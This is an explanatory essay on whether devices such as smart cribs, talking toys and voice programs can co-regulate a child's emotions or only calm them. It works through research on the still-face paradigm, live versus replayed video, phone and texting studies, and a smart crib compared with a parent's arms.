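# Can a machine co-regulate a child's emotions, or only calm them?

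## What co-regulation means and how it differs from calming

Co-regulation is when one person helps another manage a strong emotion. Psychologists mostly use the term for parents and young children. A baby can do little about its own distress, so an adult picks it up, rocks it and talks to it. Over the following years, the child learns to manage more of its distress on its own. Cribs that rock a crying baby, talking toys and hospital robots now do some soothing as well.

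Suppose a three-year-old spends ten minutes building a tower of blocks, and howls when it falls. One parent might sit on the floor, say "You worked hard on that, and now you're cross", and stay until the howling stops. Another might hand over a tablet playing a cartoon. A talking toy might detect the crying and suggest a song.

All three may end the crying, the tablet perhaps soonest, but only the parent's response had anything to do with the tower. The child's behavior affected when the toy responded but not what the response was, and the cartoon would have been the same if the child had been happy. The parent also gave the child a word for the feeling and the experience of being furious in someone's company and getting over it. The parent, who may have been irritated by the noise, had to settle too.

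Emotion regulation is the broadest term for such scenes. Paley and Hajal (2022), in *Conceptualizing Emotion Regulation and Coregulation as Family-Level Phenomena*, define it as noticing, judging, maintaining and changing emotional states to reach one's goals, whether alone or with outside help. Staying excited enough to finish a game is therefore also emotion regulation. Self-regulation is the child's part in this, the ability to manage their own arousal, attention and feelings.

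Calming means only that visible distress or arousal has gone down, regardless of the cause or what the child learned. Distraction can calm a child by moving attention off the upsetting thing. Parents often use it, and Paley and Hajal list refocusing attention among the strategies that caregivers can deliberately coach. It matters a good deal whether the child can do the refocusing next time. Suppression, which means hiding a feeling or cutting short its expression, also produces a quiet child, but it leaves the feeling and its cause unchanged. Kalaora et al. (2026), writing about adult partners, describe a shared form of suppression in which one person stops showing emotion because they do not believe the other can help. A child might draw the same conclusion about a toy that always changes the subject, though that is a conjecture.

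### Two meanings of the word

The strict meaning of co-regulation comes from research on close relationships. In *Emotional coregulation in close relationships*, Butler and Randall found that researchers used the term in confused ways and proposed a narrower definition, a "bidirectional linkage of oscillating emotional channels" that helps to keep both partners stable. The channels are what a person feels, what they show and how their body responds. In the tower scene, the child's scream raises the parent's heart rate. The parent takes a breath and speaks more softly, the sobs slow a little and, hearing this, the parent relaxes. They continue to affect each other in this way, with each swing smaller than the last.

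Butler and Randall's *Author reply* describes co-regulation as coupled oscillations that die down towards a stable level. It distinguishes this from stress buffering, in which one person copes better because another is near, and the other need not change. A parent and child who make each other more agitated also influence each other, but they don't meet this definition because they are moving away from a stable level. Bornstein and Esposito's *Coregulation* (2023) defines the term more broadly, as the mutual adaptation of partners to each other's biology and behaviour, whether or not anyone ends up calmer.

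The functional meaning of co-regulation comes from people who advise parents and teachers. *Co-Regulation From Birth Through Young Adulthood*, a 2017 guide by Katherine Rosanbalm and Desiree Murray for the FPG Child Development Institute, is written for caregivers and the people who run programmes for them. It defines co-regulation as the supportive process between caring adults and young people that fosters self-regulation. The support includes a warm, responsive relationship, surroundings that are not too demanding for the child, and direct teaching of skills such as naming a feeling or taking a deep breath. The adult need not become steadier, as long as the child returns to a manageable state and becomes more capable over time.

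The strict definition of co-regulation comes close to ruling out machines, because it requires child and partner to steady each other. A crib or a tablet has no emotional state for the child to steady, so it could at most offer something like stress buffering. A designer can make a toy act frightened and then grow calm, but whether this counts as co-regulation depends on whether a displayed emotional state is enough.

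If co-regulation is defined by its function, whether a machine can do it is an open question that evidence can settle. Rosanbalm and Murray restrict the role to "caring adults", but a functional definition has no good reason to specify in advance who performs the function. If a device reliably brought children back from distress and left them better at managing the next upset, it would be odd to deny that it had co-regulated them just because it isn't an adult.

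The adult's own state matters in the functional sense too, though for a different reason. In Harvard Health Publishing's *Co-regulation*, Lauren Marchette, a psychologist who lectures at Harvard Medical School, says a parent should first settle themselves, then acknowledge the child's feeling, watch how the child responds, and decide what to do next. An adult who skips the first step will probably do the others badly. A machine has an advantage here because it cannot lose its temper, but children learn partly by watching an adult get upset and recover, which a machine cannot show them because it doesn't get upset.

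Some robotics researchers use the word in another sense, which has little to do with distress. In *It Takes Two*, Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks (2023) use "co-regulation" to mean that child and robot share control of their interaction. In their study, a small humanoid robot called Nao told 59 schoolchildren aged 7 to 11 a story about a visit to the zoo. The children made sound effects, gestures and light displays for the robot to use, and could choose how much to take part. The activity increased the children's agency and made them more accepting of the robot, but the researchers were not trying to comfort anyone. Other roboticists, including Li, Schijve and colleagues (2026) in *Facilitating Co-regulation*, use the word for the emotional process between parent and child, so a claim that a robot "co-regulates" with children can refer to either.

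### What a caregiver brings

Research on how parents settle children repeatedly identifies five components, each of which a designer might try to build. One is contingent responsiveness, which means that the timing and kind of the parent's response depend on what the child has just done. Paley and Hajal treat it as the foundation of co-regulation and add that its form varies. In White families of European origin, it mainly takes the form of face-to-face exchange, while in parts of Africa, Asia and the Pacific Islands, touch appears to be the main form.

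In marked affect mirroring, a more specific skill, the parent reflects the child's feeling in an exaggerated or altered form, such as a mock-tragic "oh no!" over the fallen blocks. The exaggeration lets the child recognize the feeling as their own rather than the parent's.

Physiological synchrony means linked changes over time in two people's heart rate, stress hormones or other bodily measures. Its value depends on the setting. *Emotion and Feeling in Parent–Child Dyads* reviews studies that associate linked stress hormones with better adjustment in supportive, low-stress settings and with less benefit in unsupportive ones. Touch (holding, carrying and stroking) needs no words, so it is available from birth.

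Relational continuity means that the same partner, with a shared history, stays available over months and years, so it is the one component of co-regulation that a single session cannot provide. It allows someone to become an attachment figure, the particular person a child seeks when distressed and uses as a base for exploring.

### How outside help becomes the child's own skill

Newborns have few ways to regulate themselves. According to *Maternal perinatal depression and infant self-regulation*, they rely mostly on reflexes and basic bodily processes for the first two or three months, helped by a little thumb-sucking and by crying, which brings an adult. Later in the first year, babies look away from what upsets them and try to engage the adult with happier sounds. Around then they also begin to hold back movements, an ability that grows during the second year. *Emotion Regulation in Toddlerhood*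 follows the psychologist Claire Kopp, who placed the emergence of self-regulation at the beginning of the preschool years, when children can draw on their own resources and override a first impulse.

Theorists propose several routes by which the skill passes from adult to child, and these may well work together. One is expectation. A baby whom an adult reliably soothes learns what to expect when it shows distress. Another is language, an idea that *Development of motivational self-regulation in childhood* traces to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. He held that children internalise forms of speech and behaviour they first meet with other people. For example, a parent says "you're cross because it fell", some months later the child says it, and later still the child only thinks it.

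Co-regulation also includes scaffolding, in which the adult does what the child cannot yet manage and does less as the child's ability grows. Rosanbalm and Murray compare this to a bucket that the child fills as far as they can and the caregiver tops up. For an infant, the caregiver fills most of the bucket. By school age, much of the help comes before or after the event, when a parent rehearses with the child how to handle a quarrel or talks it over afterwards.

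On this account, a child who gets good support needs less of it over time, at least for upsets of the same kind. If a child needs a tablet every time a block tower falls at age three, and still does at five, the child has calmed down many times without gaining any visible skill from it.

There is plenty of evidence for this account, but much of it cannot establish cause. In ASU News' *ASU researchers study how parent-child bond can affect children’s development* (2018), the psychologist Nancy Eisenberg discusses a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, in which children with insecure or disorganised attachments were less able to regulate themselves. She cautions, "We reported only a correlation". *In Sync and in Control* pooled ten articles on 658 children and found a positive correlation between self-regulation and how well parent and child coordinated their behaviour in positive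 exchanges.

Karreman, van Tuijl and colleagues found less support for the theory in *Parenting and self-regulation in preschoolers* (2006). Across 41 studies, self-regulation had small associations with how parents exert control and no significant association with responsiveness, which is near the centre of the theory. The strength of the associations depended on how researchers had defined self-regulation, so part of the explanation may be that obeying a rule and getting over a disappointment are different skills. Still, the result should lower confidence that responsiveness alone builds self-regulation.

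Even a strong correlation could have other explanations. Parents and children usually share genes, and an even-tempered child is easier to treat warmly. Wang and Gai (2024), in *Bidirectional Relationship between Positive Parenting Behavior and Children's Self-Regulation*, tested 84 three-year-olds three times in a year. Over the first six months, positive parenting predicted changes in the children's ability to hold back impulses, and that ability predicted changes in the parenting.

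The effect of a parent's response also depends on the family's circumstances. Paley and Hajal report that European American children tend to regulate emotion less well when their parents punish or play down negative feelings, but researchers have not found the same harm in studies of Black and Latin American children. Researchers suggest that Black and Latin American parents who respond this way are preparing their children for a world where showing anger is more likely to get them punished.

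Trials that change the caregiver's behaviour avoid some of these problems. One of the best-studied programmes is Attachment and Biobehavioral Catch-up (ABC), ten sessions in which a coach comments on the spot as the caregiver responds to the child. *Effectiveness of Attachment-Based Interventions for Maltreated Children’s Well-Being* (Hong, Alvarez-Rodriguez and Villodas, 2026) reviews 30 studies, including several ABC trials. In one ABC trial with foster families, young children whose caregivers had received ABC had lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol around a separation than children whose caregivers had received a different ten-session programme. Children who had never been in foster care also had lower levels than that comparison group.

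Another trial enrolled parents who faced allegations of neglect. Eight years later, when the children were about nine, researchers took measurements from 96 of them while each child discussed stressful events with a caregiver. Children from the ABC group, which had received only ten sessions, had lower heart rates and stronger signs of the nervous activity that slows the heart. Their skin conductance, another measure of arousal, did not differ. However, Hong and colleagues found many small samples and many nonsignificant results across the 30 studies.

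The gains from family programmes more broadly look modest. In a University of Washington thesis, Campbell pooled 16 evaluations with children under five and found an average effect on emotion regulation of 0.21 standard deviations. Marchette acknowledges that there is much less evidence for older children.

Experiments support the claim that a caregiver's behaviour shapes the child's self-regulation, and some of the best evidence comes from families in serious difficulty. It is harder to say which component of that behaviour is responsible. *Effects of an Early Home Visiting Program on Maternal Depression* identifies parental sensitivity as a tested mechanism behind several of the children's gains in ABC trials, but sensitivity involves several behaviours. A parent who learns to respond more promptly probably also holds, looks at and talks to the child differently. It is therefore unclear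 whether a machine that supplies one or two of the five components supplies the ones that matter.

### Measuring a settled child

Coding a child's fussing from video is the most direct measure. Observers mark when the child cries, fusses, smiles or looks away, often second by second, so they can see when a change began. But they can't tell from the codes whether the child was comforted, absorbed in something or silenced.

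Heart rate is more informative about the body, but it can be hard to interpret. It rises with movement as well as distress, and it can fall when something captures a child's attention, so a slower heart rate during a cartoon doesn't necessarily mean the child is calmer. Heart rate variability (HRV) is the variation in the time between heartbeats. Its fast component, called respiratory sinus arrhythmia, follows the breath and is an index of activity in the parasympathetic nervous system, which calms the body and acts on the heart through the vagus nerve. Higher values generally go with a settled state, but higher is not always better. Bornstein and Esposito describe the capacity to engage and disengage this vagal activity as an appropriate response to stress, so a dip during a hard task followed by a recovery can be a good sign.

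Cortisol comes from the adrenal glands, and researchers usually measure it in saliva. It changes over tens of minutes, too slowly to show which of a parent's words helped. It also follows a daily rhythm, so a single low reading proves little. In the neglect trial, children whose parents had received ABC had higher morning cortisol than the comparison children and a steeper fall over the day, which is the more typical pattern.

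Parent questionnaires cover weeks of ordinary life that laboratory studies miss. But parents' moods and hopes also affect their answers, and a parent who has bought a device or taken a course usually knows which answers would indicate success.

These measures bear on three outcomes, and a machine may achieve one without the others. The first is that the child is quieter now, which researchers can establish from coded video. The second is that the child's body has settled. Researchers need heart rate, HRV or cortisol to show this, because a child who has learned to hide distress can be silent while their heart races. The third is that the child is better able to handle the next upset, with less help or none. Researchers can show this only with a later upset, a comparison group that went without the device, and a test with the device out of the room.

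## When a parent's face freezes, or is on a phone or video link

Since the 1970s, psychologists have removed parts of a parent's behaviour to find out which ones comfort a child. They have asked mothers to stop responding, shown babies a recording of their mother instead of live video, and limited schoolgirls who had just been stressed to a phone call or typed messages with a parent. In all these experiments, any comfort came from a person.

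### The still face

In 1978 the American psychologist Edward Tronick and his colleagues described a short procedure now known as the still-face paradigm. A parent sits opposite a baby in an infant seat and plays as usual. The parent then stops responding and looks at the baby with a neutral expression, without speaking or touching. Finally the parent starts playing again, in what researchers call the reunion. Li, Woudstra and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of the Still-Face Paradigm on Infant Behavior*, used the procedure with four-month-olds in the Netherlands and China. They allowed two minutes for the first phase and one minute for each of the others, with no toys or pacifiers.

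When a parent's face freezes, babies typically smile less, look at the parent less and fuss more. *Pre-linguistic infants employ complex communicative loops to engage mothers in social exchanges* reports that, from as early as three months old, babies vocalised for longer during the still face than before it. The paper's explanation is that babies babble and gaze at the parent to keep the exchange going, and turn away or comfort themselves to keep their own arousal down.

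The still-face effect is one of the more dependable findings in infant research. Mesman, van IJzendoorn and Bakermans-Kranenburg (2009), in *The Many Faces of the Still-Face Paradigm*, reviewed more than 80 studies and found it in boys and girls, in families at high and low risk, and with phases of different lengths. *Universality without uniformity* tested three-month-olds in Münster, Germany, and in Kichwa families in rural Ecuador. The time babies spent looking at the adult fell by 1.0 standard deviation in Münster and 1.78 in Ecuador, both large by the conventional threshold of 0.8. The adult was an experimenter, so babies evidently expect responses from people other than their parents.

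But individual babies vary a lot. In the Dutch and Chinese families, fewer than 15% of babies showed the full textbook pattern of smiling less during the still face and then partly recovering. Around two thirds did not fuss in any of the three phases. *The association of maternal-infant interactive behavior, dyadic frontal alpha asymmetry* reports that, in a smartphone-adapted version of the procedure, 68% of babies showed the expected change in positive emotion and 53% showed it in negative emotion. Testing a soothing device on a handful of babies could therefore easily give the wrong idea of how babies in general respond.

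Babies do not recover at once when the parent starts responding again. Mesman and colleagues found that they were still less positive and more negative in the reunion than they had been at the start. In *Zoom, Zoom, Baby!*, three-month-olds' average score for negative emotion, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.27 when the mother's face went still and fell by only 0.09 when she resumed. At six months it rose by 0.19 and fell by 0.05. Li and colleagues found that negative emotion fell slightly on average when mothers resumed, but kept rising when fathers did. It would be unfair to expect a device to end a baby's distress at once, since even a responsive parent evidently does not.

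*Effects of Maternal Depression in the Still-Face Paradigm* (Graham, Blissett and colleagues, 2018) pooled seven studies to test whether babies who are used to an unresponsive parent mind the still face less. Depressed mothers tend to be less responsive and more withdrawn, but their babies showed the same changes from phase to phase as other babies. They smiled more during the still face itself, perhaps to win their mother back or to manage their own distress. The comparison is a little shaky because the researchers could not get usable data from four other eligible studies, but it suggests that babies keep wanting responses even when they get fewer of them.

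It is less clear what upsets babies about a still face. The parent stops moving, speaking and touching, and also stops responding to what the baby does. Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2017), in *Neonates' responses to repeated exposure to a still face*, tried the procedure twice on 84 newborns no more than four days old. The newborns looked away and cried more during the still face both times, though they had hardly had time to learn how people usually respond to them. Either babies are born expecting a response, or they find a silent, motionless face unpleasant whatever they expect. The still-face procedure cannot distinguish between these explanations.

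### Why a parent need not respond perfectly

When Tronick and his colleagues examined ordinary play closely, they found that mothers and babies were often out of step. He therefore did not take the still-face experiment to mean that good parents respond to everything. For example, a baby looks away to take a break while the mother is still tickling. She leans in to regain the baby's attention, and the baby turns further away. She then sits back and waits, and after a few seconds the baby looks round and smiles. Pairs are usually said to be in matching states only about 30% of the time.

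Tronick's explanation, the mutual regulation model, treats these mismatches as normal and emphasises repairing them. As Li and colleagues summarise it, the still face is an unusually long and intense mismatch. The baby signals for the parent to repair it, for instance by fussing, and if that fails, tries to manage alone, for instance by looking away. In ordinary play the signals usually work. On this view, a baby who goes through many small mismatches and repairs learns that a bad moment can end and that their own behaviour helps to end it. This is a plausible way for outside help to turn into self-regulation.

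The still-face results fit this explanation without proving it. Mesman and colleagues found that babies of more sensitive mothers showed more positive emotion during the still face. Babies who showed more positive and less negative emotion were also more likely to be securely attached at one year, meaning they could seek comfort from the parent and then return to exploring. Both findings are correlations, and an easygoing temperament could partly explain them.

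If the model is right, a machine's error rate is a poor guide to how well it can co-regulate. All machines will sometimes misread a child, as all parents do. Suppose a talking toy mistook a child's sobbing for laughter and told a joke. A parent who made that mistake would see the child's face crumple and try something else. To do the same, the toy would have to detect that the child was more upset and link this to the joke. If it just told another joke, it would leave the mismatch unrepaired, however quickly it answered.

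### The same mother, live or recorded

To find out whether babies care about contingency itself, researchers needed a parent who kept moving, smiling and talking but stopped responding. In the 1980s Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen did this with closed-circuit television. Mother and baby sat apart and could see and hear each other over a video link. At first the link was live, so the mother could answer the baby's noises and expressions. Then the experimenters played the baby a recording of the mother from earlier in the session. Her face, voice and smiles were the same as before, but their timing was now unrelated to what the baby was doing.

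*Social implications arise in embodied music cognition research* notes that four two-month-olds looked at their mother significantly less during the replay than during the live exchange. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* rightly describes the replay as a more stringent test than the still face, since a motionless face can't explain the result. But four babies are very few, and the replay has to come after the live exchange, by which time a two-month-old may be tired or bored.

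Other teams repeated the experiment with mixed results. Philippe Rochat and colleagues reported in 1998 that young babies did not distinguish the live mother from the replay. A year later, Jacqueline Nadel and colleagues found that two-month-olds did. Nadel's team switched from live to replay and back to live without a break. If babies lose interest during the replay and regain it afterwards, tiredness is an unlikely explanation. Babies seem able to notice when a familiar person stops responding to them, though it is less certain how reliably they do so at two months.

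John Watson and György Gergely proposed that babies do this by tracking two probabilities. The forward probability is how often a particular event follows something the baby does. The backward probability is how often the baby had just done something when that event happens. Suppose a baby coos ten times and the mother says "hello!" ten times, seven of them in answer to a coo. Both probabilities are 0.7. A musical mobile that plays after every coo, but also plays ninety times on its own, has a forward probability of 1.0 and a backward probability of only 0.1. A baby who tracked only the forward probability would think they controlled the mobile completely.

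The baby's own body scores close to 1.0 in both directions, because every kick comes with the sight and feel of a moving leg. According to Gergely and Watson, babies prefer this perfect contingency for about the first three months, and it helps them work out which parts of the world are themselves. After that, they come to prefer things that respond often but imperfectly, mostly people. Gergely and Watson later used the same mechanism to explain what babies gain from marked mirroring. The best-known evidence for the change is a 1985 experiment by Lorraine Bahrick and Watson, in which five-month-olds looked longer at a recording of kicking legs than at a live picture of their own. But the recording was not contingent at all, so the experiment shows that babies lose interest in perfect contingency, not that they prefer the imperfect, social kind.

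More recent work complicates the idea of a clean switch. In *Self or (M)other?*, researchers touched babies while the babies watched a video of an adult being touched, either in time with them or out of time. They argue that babies preferred the matching touch, which normally helps people identify their own bodies, when their mother was present. The researchers thought it unlikely that touch applied by hand was too inexact to count as perfectly contingent, because children often miss small delays. In an earlier experiment, children as old as nine judged a sight and a touch to be simultaneous when they were 1.2 seconds apart.

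These experiments separate recorded media from responsive media. A lullaby track or a cartoon resembles the replayed mother, while a program that listens and answers has some of the contingency that the replay lacked. If Gergely and Watson are right, the program shouldn't answer identically every time, or an older baby might treat it more like a light switch than like company. A designer could prevent that by randomizing the answers, so imperfection alone can't make a partner social. When a mother misses a response, there is a reason, such as tiredness or a misunderstanding, and she can do something about it.

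The double-video method can't tell us whether babies want contingency from anything that offers it or only from a person, because, as *A Non-Humanoid Robot in the "Uncanny Valley"* points out, only a human can respond flexibly enough to play the live partner. That study avoided the problem by testing two- and three-year-olds with a robot that did not look human. Also, a baby who looks at a screen for longer is more interested but not necessarily comforted, and none of the babies had been upset beforehand.

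### A phone call and typed messages

The evidence about comfort comes from older children. Seltzer, Ziegler and Pollak (2010), in *Social vocalizations can release oxytocin in humans*, tested whether a mother's voice alone could affect a stressed child's hormones. Scientific American's *A phone call from Mom reduces stress as well as a hug* describes the experiment. The researchers had 61 girls aged 7 to 12 speak in public and do arithmetic in front of strangers. Afterwards, 19 spent 15 minutes with their mothers, who comforted them with words and touch. Another 20 talked to their mothers on the phone for 15 minutes. The remaining 22 had no contact with their mothers and watched an emotionally neutral film.

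The researchers measured cortisol in seven saliva samples, and oxytocin, a hormone associated with bonding and close contact, in four urine samples. By the end, cortisol was about equally low in the girls who had seen their mothers and those who had phoned them, and much higher in the girls who had no contact. Oxytocin rose to similar levels in both contact groups. The Royal Society's *Mum's the word* notes that cortisol fell faster in the girls who were with their mothers, so their mothers' physical presence may still have had some extra benefit.

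A phone call carries both words and the sound of a voice. Seltzer, Prososki and colleagues (2011), in *Instant messages vs. speech*, tried to separate the effects of the two by adding a group who could only type. They recruited 68 girls aged seven and a half to 12 and put them through the same kind of test, in front of an audience trained to keep a neutral expression. The girls then had 15 minutes with their mothers in person, by phone or by instant message, or rested alone, with 17 girls in each group. The researchers asked the mothers to be as supportive as they could, and compared each girl's hormone levels before the test with those half an hour after it.

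Girls who had typed messages to their mothers had as much cortisol as girls who had rested alone, and no more oxytocin. Girls who had phoned their mothers or seen them in person had higher oxytocin, and their cortisol had dropped below its starting level. The phone and in-person groups did not detectably differ. The researchers concluded that the effect came from the comforting sound of a familiar voice, not from the content of the words.

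That conclusion goes further than the experiment can support, because typing changed the timing of the exchange as well as removing the mother's voice. The girls often typed much faster than their mothers, and one mother's message was about how slowly she typed. A girl who had to wait for each reply after a miserable quarter of an hour was getting less contingent responses. The researchers acknowledge this, and suggest that failed attempts to get comfort may have added to the girls' stress. They add that girls of that age may not have been used to texting their parents. Most of the messages were also rather general, such as "I am sure you did great!", and the mothers knew that the researchers could read them.

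The groups were also small. The reported statistics correspond to 54 girls for cortisol and 55 for oxytocin, about 14 per group, so a modest difference between phoning and being there could have gone unnoticed. Neither study included boys. The texting study left out children who were adopted or who had experienced abuse or neglect, some of whom might respond differently to a parent's voice.

Even so, the two studies are unusually relevant to machines. They used children who were actually stressed and measured whether their bodies had settled, which is more than most studies of soothing devices do. Their biggest gap for this purpose is that every voice belonged to the child's own mother. Without a group who talked to a kind stranger, we can't tell how much of the benefit came from hearing a warm voice and how much from hearing their mother's. The researchers also didn't bring the girls back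 to see how they handled a later upset.

### A parent on a screen

Younger children are not good at telephone calls because they point, nod, and talk about what is in front of them, none of which the listener can see. Video should help, but it could also backfire by reminding a small child that the parent is somewhere else.

Tarasuik, Galligan and Kaufman (2011), in *Almost Being There*, tested 41 children aged 17 months to five years. Each child played with a parent in an unfamiliar room, and the parent then left twice, for up to five minutes each time. During one absence the parent appeared on a computer screen and could talk with the child. During the other the child was alone, though the parent could watch. The video came first half the time.

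With the video link, 85% of the children stayed content for the whole five minutes. Without it, 37% did, and half had started crying or tried to leave within about 80 seconds. Among the under-threes, 41% moved towards the returning parent after being left alone, compared with 6% after the video separation. Small children seek closeness when they are distressed, so this difference suggests that the video prevented distress in many of them.

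The researchers conclude that a parent on video can make a young child feel secure, but the results for play support this less well. Children played in 97% of the scored ten-second intervals when the parent was in the room, 40% when the parent was on screen, and 50% when they had no contact but stayed in the study room. A child who feels secure should explore, yet the children with video explored no more than the children without contact did while they stayed. The researchers reasonably suggest that talking to a parent on a screen may have been a game in itself, but then novelty could also have kept the children happy. Children with more experience of video calls behaved no differently, which is evidence against the novelty explanation.

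A second experiment tested whether seeing the parent mattered or hearing the parent's voice was enough. Tarasuik, Galligan and Kaufman (2013), in *Seeing is Believing but is Hearing?*, gave 25 children aged two to three and a half a video link during one absence of the parent and a voice-only link during another. With video, 88% of the children stayed content throughout, compared with 64% with voice alone. They also played a little more and were in slightly better spirits with video, but talked to the parent about as much with either link.

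In the first experiment, children aged between two and two and a half coped worst with video, lasting a median of 70 seconds, but there were only seven of them. The second experiment did not suggest that video upsets this age group in particular. It included nine children that young, and at most three children of any age failed to last the full five minutes with video.

Together with the phone studies, these results suggest that whether a voice is enough for a child depends on age. A voice helped girls aged seven to 12 a great deal, while toddlers gained from seeing a face as well. The studies measured different things, so the comparison is loose, but it gives some reason to doubt that a toy with a voice and no expressive face would suit a two-year-old as well as it suits a ten-year-old.

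In the video experiments, the link prevented distress in children who were calm when the separation began. Unlike the phone studies, these experiments didn't test whether a parent could soothe a child who was already crying, because the parent went back in once a child became distressed. Nearly all the children whose attachment the researchers assessed were also securely attached, and a child with a more anxious or distant relationship might take less comfort from a parent's face on a screen.

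### Comfort without the parent

None of this evidence shows that a machine can comfort a child by itself. In each case, the phone or screen only transmitted what a parent was doing at the time. The mother on the phone heard how her daughter sounded and chose what to say, and her daughter had been comforted by that voice for years.

This argument is less decisive than it would have been in 2010, because a program can now talk with a child aloud, in a warm tone and without long pauses. It supplies the voice and quick replies that the typed messages lacked. If the voice and quick replies lowered the girls' cortisol, a program might lower it too, but it would not if the girls needed their own mother. Seltzer's experiments included neither a program nor a stranger, so they are compatible with both possibilities.

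Software can now imitate a particular person's voice from a recorded sample, so a child could hear their mother's voice when she isn't on the line. If Seltzer and colleagues are right that the familiar sound itself provides the comfort, a good copy should comfort a child nearly as well as a call. But the girls may have been comforted by knowing that their mother was there, had heard how the test went and was on their side. In that case, a copy would work only while the child believed it was really her. A child who found out might then get less comfort from real calls as well.

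Adiyaman University Research Hospital's *AI-Generated Maternal Voice Storytelling During Pediatric Adenotonsillectomy* is a registered trial in Turkey planned for 90 children aged 3 to 12 who are having their tonsils and adenoids removed. One group will hear a personalised story through headphones, in a synthetic voice based on a recording of their mother. A second group will hear relaxing music, and a third will wear silent headphones. The researchers will compare the children's stress responses, how much anaesthetic they need, and emergence delirium, which is confusion and agitation that some children have on waking. The trial was not yet recruiting as of its July 2026 registry entry.

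The trial could show that a copied voice helps a child's body to settle, but it is very different from a conversation with an upset child. The children receive a sedative before the story starts, they are under general anaesthetic for much of it, and the story does not change in response to them. In Murray and Trevarthen's terms, it is closer to the replay than to the live mother. No group hears the same story in the mother's real voice or in a stranger's, so a good result might be due to the story rather than the voice.

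An earlier and much smaller trial, *maternal voice on anesthetic emergence period*, made one of the missing comparisons by assigning ten patients to wake from surgery to a recording of either their mother or a stranger. To learn whether a machine can provide comfort of its own, researchers would need to combine that comparison with Seltzer's stress test. Some children would talk to their mother by phone, some to a friendly stranger, and some to what they knew was a voice program, using either its own voice or a copy of their mother's. A second stressful task a few weeks later, with nobody to talk to, would show whether any of the children had become better at coping alone.

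## A smart crib compared with a parent's arms

A smart crib is a bassinet that rocks a baby and plays white noise, usually faster and louder when its microphone picks up crying. Unlike a phone or a video link, it doesn't connect the baby to another person. But it imitates what many parents do with a crying newborn, so researchers can have a machine and a parent soothe the same baby in much the same way.

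*Infant crying and the calming response* (Möller, de Vente and Rodenburg, 2019) compared soothing by a smart crib with soothing by a parent. The study took place in Amsterdam with 69 babies up to six months old, nearly all of whom came with their mothers. Both kinds of soothing followed a method devised by Harvey Karp, an American paediatrician. Karp holds that sensations like those in the womb set off a built-in calming response, and he recommends swaddling, holding the baby on its side or stomach, shushing, swinging and sucking. The crib supplies swaddling, sound and movement.

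Each baby went through one round with the parent and one with the crib, and the researchers varied which came first. Each round had three two-minute phases. The baby began on the parent's lap while the parent kept fairly still. The experimenter then took the baby, lowered it suddenly by about 20 centimetres to trigger the startle reflex, and laid it on its back on a mat two metres from the parent, who turned away. Finally, the experimenter swaddled the baby, keeping a neutral face and avoiding eye contact, and the soothing began.

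The parent held the baby sideways against their chest, shushed close to its ear and made small jiggling movements, as they had practised with the experimenter. In the other round, the baby lay on its back while the crib moved 6 centimetres to either side about three times a second and played white noise at 84 decibels. The crib stayed on this setting, its highest, whatever the baby did.

Observers watched video and combined cries, facial tension and movement into one standardised fussing score, with higher scores meaning more fussing. They could not score fussing while babies were on the lap, because most faced away from the cameras. Electrodes recorded heart rate in beats per minute and heart rate variability (HRV) in milliseconds.

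| Measure | Soothed by | On lap | On back | During soothing | p, on back vs. soothing | p, parent vs. crib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fussing | Parent | – | 0.46 | −0.60 | < .001 | .088 |
| | Crib | – | 0.48 | −0.34 | < .001 | |
| Heart rate | Parent | 149.0 | 151.4 | 146.3 | .021 | .027 |
| | Crib | 152.6 | 154.8 | 143.8 | < .001 | |
| HRV | Parent | 16.3 | 14.2 | 15.9 | .073 | .014 |
| | Crib | 16.4 | 14.0 | 13.1 | .230 | |

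The p-values give the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below .05. Fussing fell sharply in both rounds. It fell a little more with the parent, but that difference was not significant. Heart rate fell by about 5 beats a minute with the parent and 11 in the crib. Heart rate variability (HRV) rose in the parent's arms and fell slightly in the crib. Neither HRV change was significant alone, but the difference between them was.

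### Does the crib calm while the parent regulates?

The experiment is too weak to show that the crib calms the baby while the parent regulates it, though its results suggest this. On this interpretation, the crib quietens the baby and slows its heart, but only the parent restores its parasympathetic activity.

One reason is that Möller and colleagues report more than twenty tests on these measures and, as they acknowledge, did not correct for running so many. Correcting for just the three direct comparisons between parent and crib would lower the significance threshold from .05 to about .017. The HRV difference would then be narrowly significant, but the heart rate difference would not. Neither would be significant after correcting for all the tests. The crib's lead on heart rate is also partly due to the babies' hearts already beating about 3 beats a minute faster before the crib began to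 move.

Möller and colleagues suspect that the crib's HRV result is spurious. They considered whether the babies were reacting to novelty, but expected novelty to raise heart rate and fussing too, and to wear off within two minutes. This is reasonable, but it is a little convenient to distrust the HRV and accept the heart rate when both came from the same heartbeats. HRV was also clearly lower in the crib than on the parent's lap (p < .001), a difference that would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

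The combination is still odd, because the variation between beats usually grows when a heart slows down. Breathing might explain it, since a baby who breathed faster or more shallowly while the crib shook could have lower HRV without being more stressed. The researchers did not report breathing measurements. Posture can also affect the heart, and the babies lay on their backs in the crib but on their sides in the parent's arms.

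Even if the HRV difference is real, it is hard to attribute to the relationship between parent and baby. The parents were following a script that did not let them talk to the baby, feed it or try something else if the jiggling failed. The crib was not responding to the baby either, although it is called smart because it can respond to cries. The experiment therefore compared the sensations of a parent's arms with those of the crib, and the parent's arms provided warmth, smell and the pressure of a body.

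Some evidence suggests that the person holding the baby need not be a parent. Möller and colleagues cite a vaccination trial in which a researcher used all five of Karp's techniques on babies straight after the injection. Those babies cried for less time than babies who had drunk water or sugar solution beforehand and were then comforted in the usual way.

To isolate the effect of responding, researchers could put one group of babies in cribs that reacted to their cries, and another in cribs that replayed movements triggered by a different baby. Both groups would get the same rocking and noise, but only the first would get it in response to their own cries. The replayed movements would serve the same purpose as the replayed video of the mother in the closed-circuit television experiment.

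Younger babies calmed more than older ones with the parent, but not in the crib, which weakly suggests that something besides the sensations mattered. During parental soothing, fussing fell by 1.05 on average, and the fall was about 0.4 smaller for each extra ten weeks of age. Möller and colleagues suggest that the parents' shushing and swinging varied in strength, whereas the crib's were equally strong for every baby. A parent can feel a baby relax or stiffen and may adjust without meaning to, so the script may not have removed responsiveness completely, but nobody measured what the parents' hands were doing.

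The distress was also mild. Only 40% of the babies showed the startle reflex, and heart rate did not rise significantly when they lay on the mat. The crib might not settle a baby who is screaming.

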